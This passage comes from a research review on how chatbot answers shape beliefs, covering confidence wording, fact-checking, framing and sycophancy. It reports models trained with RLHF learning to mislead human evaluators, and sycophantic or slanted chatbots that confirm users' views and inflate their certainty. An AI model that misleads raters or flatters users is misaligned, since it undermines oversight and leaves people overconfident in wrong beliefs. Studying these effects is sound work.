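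Other research on style has had mixed results. Yazan (2026) found that a warm style increased reliance on a chatbot indirectly, by making people more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 804 people imagine themselves in a quarrel and read a reply about their behaviour. Replies that took their side made them feel more in the right, but it made no difference whether the style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Perhaps style matters more when people have no opinion of their own about the answer.

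### Confidence and length

A model may estimate well whether its answer is right without conveying that estimate to the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 301 Americans and three older models: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities.

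One measure, the AUC, is the chance that a right answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could from the text.

The other measure, expected calibration error, compares confidence with accuracy:

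ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|

The researchers group ratings by confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of ratings in each group. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50% confident in 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The error is 0.6 × |0.9 − 0.6| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.5| = 0.18. Readers had much larger errors than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because the readers were overconfident.

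Some of that overconfidence may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone with a reasonable idea of how often chatbots are right on ordinary questions would look overconfident on these. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

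In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer ones made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". These readers seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy, like the people in Wood's study who agreed more with a message that contained more arguments.

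Simply trusting the models less wouldn't have helped these readers much. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when people use a chatbot to check claims. They showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, and others saw fact-checks written by people. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones scores 30 points.

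Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points. ChatGPT's assessments changed it by −4.5 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −10.0 to 0.9). ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but it confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones, called 4 of them false and was unsure about 13. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT could rarely do. Participants also knew which assessments came from ChatGPT but didn't know who had written the human ones, so the label may explain part of the difference.

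The harm came when ChatGPT called true headlines false, which lowered belief in them by 12.8 points, and when it was unsure about false headlines, which raised belief in them by 9.1 points. The second result rests on only two headlines. It may have arisen because ChatGPT's unsure replies often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support.

That version of ChatGPT was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. It had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, which drew on different news outlets. After consulting the chatbot, people trusted true headlines more and false ones less, even when its politics opposed their own. But their trust also changed significantly when the chatbot was wrong or reached no conclusion.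 So newer chatbots seem to be better fact-checkers because they make fewer mistakes, while readers still have trouble recognising the remaining ones.

Many people now use chatbots to check facts. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In a sample of 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). Because the professionals often disagreed about the right verdict, Grok's disagreement rate of about 42% can't be treated as its error rate.

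### Training on human approval

If raters fail to notice the errors in convincing answers, RLHF makes a model more likely to produce such answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this by comparing how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right rose by 24% on a question-answering test and 18% on a programming test.

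Nobody had told these models to mislead anyone. The study used ordinary training methods, whereas earlier work had used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. It is therefore some of the best evidence that text can become more misleading without any instruction to persuade.

More recent studies have examined which answers people approve of. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. All four did about equally well on a general-knowledge test, but when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

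In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of these versions. They rated the objective version significantly lower than the others for respect and satisfaction. Its average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on different questions, so they point out that these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers. People may have disliked the way the objective version expressed disagreement.

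Approval doesn't seem to keep rising as models become more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the baseline and the sycophantic versions. A larger experiment in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that people enjoyed an extra-sycophantic model less than an ordinary one and thought it less useful. They also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. But Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a model that took their side to one that didn't, and trusted it more. These results are compatible if people dislike a model less agreeable than they are used to, but don't want a more agreeable one. Training on ratings would then tend to keep models about as sycophantic as they are now.

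### Agreement and certainty

Sycophantic answers can make people more certain of their views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 paper by Steve Rathje and five colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Researchers told some chatbots to affirm participants' views on divisive political issues and others to question them, while a control group talked about owning dogs and cats (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). The affirming chatbot 7increased the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 points and their certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*.

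Those chatbots had instructions to agree. GPT-4o without special instructions, which is closer to ordinary use, didn't significantly increase extremity. In the third experiment, which separated flattery from facts, one-sided facts were the main cause of the increases in extremity and certainty, while flattery mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. People also tended to see the affirming chatbot as unbiased.

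In the study by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model. Those whose model took their side were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and about 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship, than those whose model didn't. Everyone in the experiment used a model, so some of the difference could be due to the model that didn't take people's side making them doubt themselves.

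Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement could mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. The true rule is that all the numbers are even, but the person suspects that they must be even and increase by two. After seeing another example d, a rational person updates the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

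p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Suppose the suspected rule allows 50 sequences, the true rule allows 1,000, and the person starts out thinking the two rules equally likely. The chatbot gives 8, 10, 12. If the person assumes that the chatbot picks at random from the sequences the true rule allows, the probability of getting this example was 1/50 under the suspected rule and 1/1,000 under the true one. The person would then conclude that the suspected rule is 20 times as likely as the true one, which gives it a probability of about 95%. But if the chatbot picked 8, 10, 12 because it fitted the person's guess, the example is no evidence for that guess.

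Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who guessed the rule in three rounds and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
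| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The researchers told a fifth group's chatbot to be flattering but didn't tell it how to choose sequences, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. So the choice of examples probably did more harm than the flattery did, which is in line with Rathje's third experiment. The chatbot's examples were valid under the true rule, so a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with them.

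People in this game depended almost entirely on the chatbot for evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann studied a wider range of decisions, with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and giving to strangers. Participants first said which way they leaned, then either talked to a chatbot before deciding or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Before seeing the results, 82.3% of 249 experts expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

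Chatting with the chatbot brought people's views closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no chat. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence but didn't push people further apart than having no chat.

One reason may be that when there are 63% more arguments in favour than against, nearly two in five are still against. A person who had thought of only one side would learn something from them. In the guessing game, people got such help only when a sequence happened to contradict their guess. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people who expect flattery can allow for it, and the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more. Their results are the strongest evidence here against the view that sycophantic advice generally distorts people's decisions,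 though they don't show that people can correct for a bias they don't expect.

### Slanted help

A model can also influence people through the way it frames a topic. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4 Turbo. All three gave the same accurate budget facts. One stressed domestic priorities such as education and healthcare, one favoured higher defence spending, and one was neutral. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the other two shifted their preferences, measured on an 8-point scale, towards their chatbot's framing.

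Wise and colleagues also report that some people moved the other way. About a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured lower spending, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured higher spending. The evidence for this backfire is weaker because it comes largely from the researchers' reading of the conversations. Also, 178 of the 514 people recruited didn't complete the study, and those who disliked their chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

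These chatbots favoured one side, so the experiment lies between ordinary help and deliberate persuasion. Users might not notice the slant, since the facts were correct and nobody disclosed it. Wise and colleagues describe similar results from a 2025 study by a different Fisher and colleagues, in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions and changed how they divided a budget. Recognising the bias did little to reduce these effects.

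Help with writing could have similar effects. Naveed and Fain cite research showing that AI assistance can change both what people write and what they believe. Their second experiment measured only the writing. In it, 198 people wrote emails of complaint and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Those given the objective version added an average of 14.7 words, compared with 6.7 for those given the milder sycophantic version, but the final emails didn't differ significantly in quality. This suggests that sycophantic feedback does little harm on an easy task where the writer already knows the facts. The experiment didn't test what happens when an assistant suggests opinions or makes up evidence.

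### What makes readers more careful

Checking an answer seems to help, but many people don't do it. Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button, optional for some and compulsory for the rest, that checked whether evidence supported the answer. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and that nearly half of those with a choice clicked it.

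People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, so comparing them with people who don't check can't prove that checking made the difference. The compulsory button avoids this problem if researchers compare everyone who had it with everyone who didn't. But a button that gives reliable verdicts is easier to build for an experiment, where the researchers know which answers are false, than for a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

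Whether people check a chatbot's answer may depend more on their habits than on the answer. Yazan found that it depended mainly on how much people already trusted chatbots. Some checked everything, and others trusted the chatbot by default. When DeVerna and colleagues made ChatGPT's assessments optional, about half of the participants looked at nearly all of them and the rest looked at only a few. Verification left to users will therefore miss many of the people who need it most.

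Checking does not always lead to the right answer. In Yazan's study, people who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. This may reflect differences between the people who chose each method.

Honest wording can help people who never check. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers understood phrases such as "I am not sure" and lowered their confidence accordingly. To estimate the benefit of matching the wording to the model's own confidence, they used the rule

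low wording if p ≤ θ₁, medium if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂, high if p > θ₂

where p is the model's confidence and θ₁ and θ₂ are two cut-off points. They kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording fitted the rule. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They didn't choose more right answers themselves, however. A warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't supply the right one.

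This was a reanalysis of existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to such a system over time. The system would also need a reasonable estimate of its own accuracy. A chatbot that sounded unsure at random would make people less confident without helping them decide which answers to doubt.

Separate confidence labels have had less effect. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 people read chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources, and others saw no indicator. The indicators had small effects on people's perceptions at first, and none after people were told whether the answer was right. The later loss of effect doesn't make the indicators useless, since nobody needs a confidence label once they know whether an answer is right. People were sceptical of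 the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

Interviews with eight users suggest one reason. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. That user would be worse off seeing a high-confidence label on a wrong answer than seeing no label.

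Labels that only identify text as machine-written have been the least effective. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the same replies about a quarrel and told some that an AI had written them and others that a person had. The label did not significantly change how much a sycophantic reply convinced people that they were in the right. This isn't very surprising, because readers can't tell whether a reply is true or one-sided just from knowing that a machine wrote it, which chatbot users usually know already.

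### Why these effects are hard to size

When researchers tell a model to argue for a policy, it pushes everyone in the treated group in the same direction, and the average change in belief measures the effect. Ordinary answers push people in different directions, depending on what they ask and whether the answer is right. Suppose a right answer moves people 20 points towards the truth and a wrong answer moves them 20 points away. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, the average gain is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points. If it is right 70% of the time, the gain is 8 points. The chatbot helps on average in both cases, but each wrong answer still moves people 20 points away from the truth.

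An experiment in which every answer is wrong, such as Liao and Sundar's, can measure the damage a wrong answer does but not how often wrong answers occur. Estimating the total damage also requires an error rate for the questions people really ask, which differs between subjects and changes with each new model. Errors are probably also more common on obscure subjects, where people are least able to notice them because they know the least.

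A chatbot's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together than no chatbot did. If they had compared only their two chatbots, they could have reported from the same data that sycophancy keeps people further apart. For a wrong answer, the fairest comparison might be with whatever the person would have read instead, which could be a good encyclopaedia article or a worse website.

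The studies also measure different things, including credibility, trust in headlines, certainty and choices, so we can't average their results and compare them with the 8- or 10-point change from a political conversation. Nearly all of them cover a single session. Someone who asks a chatbot several questions a day might gradually learn when to doubt it, as people did in the quiz when Claude kept arguing for wrong answers, but probably only on subjects they already know something about.
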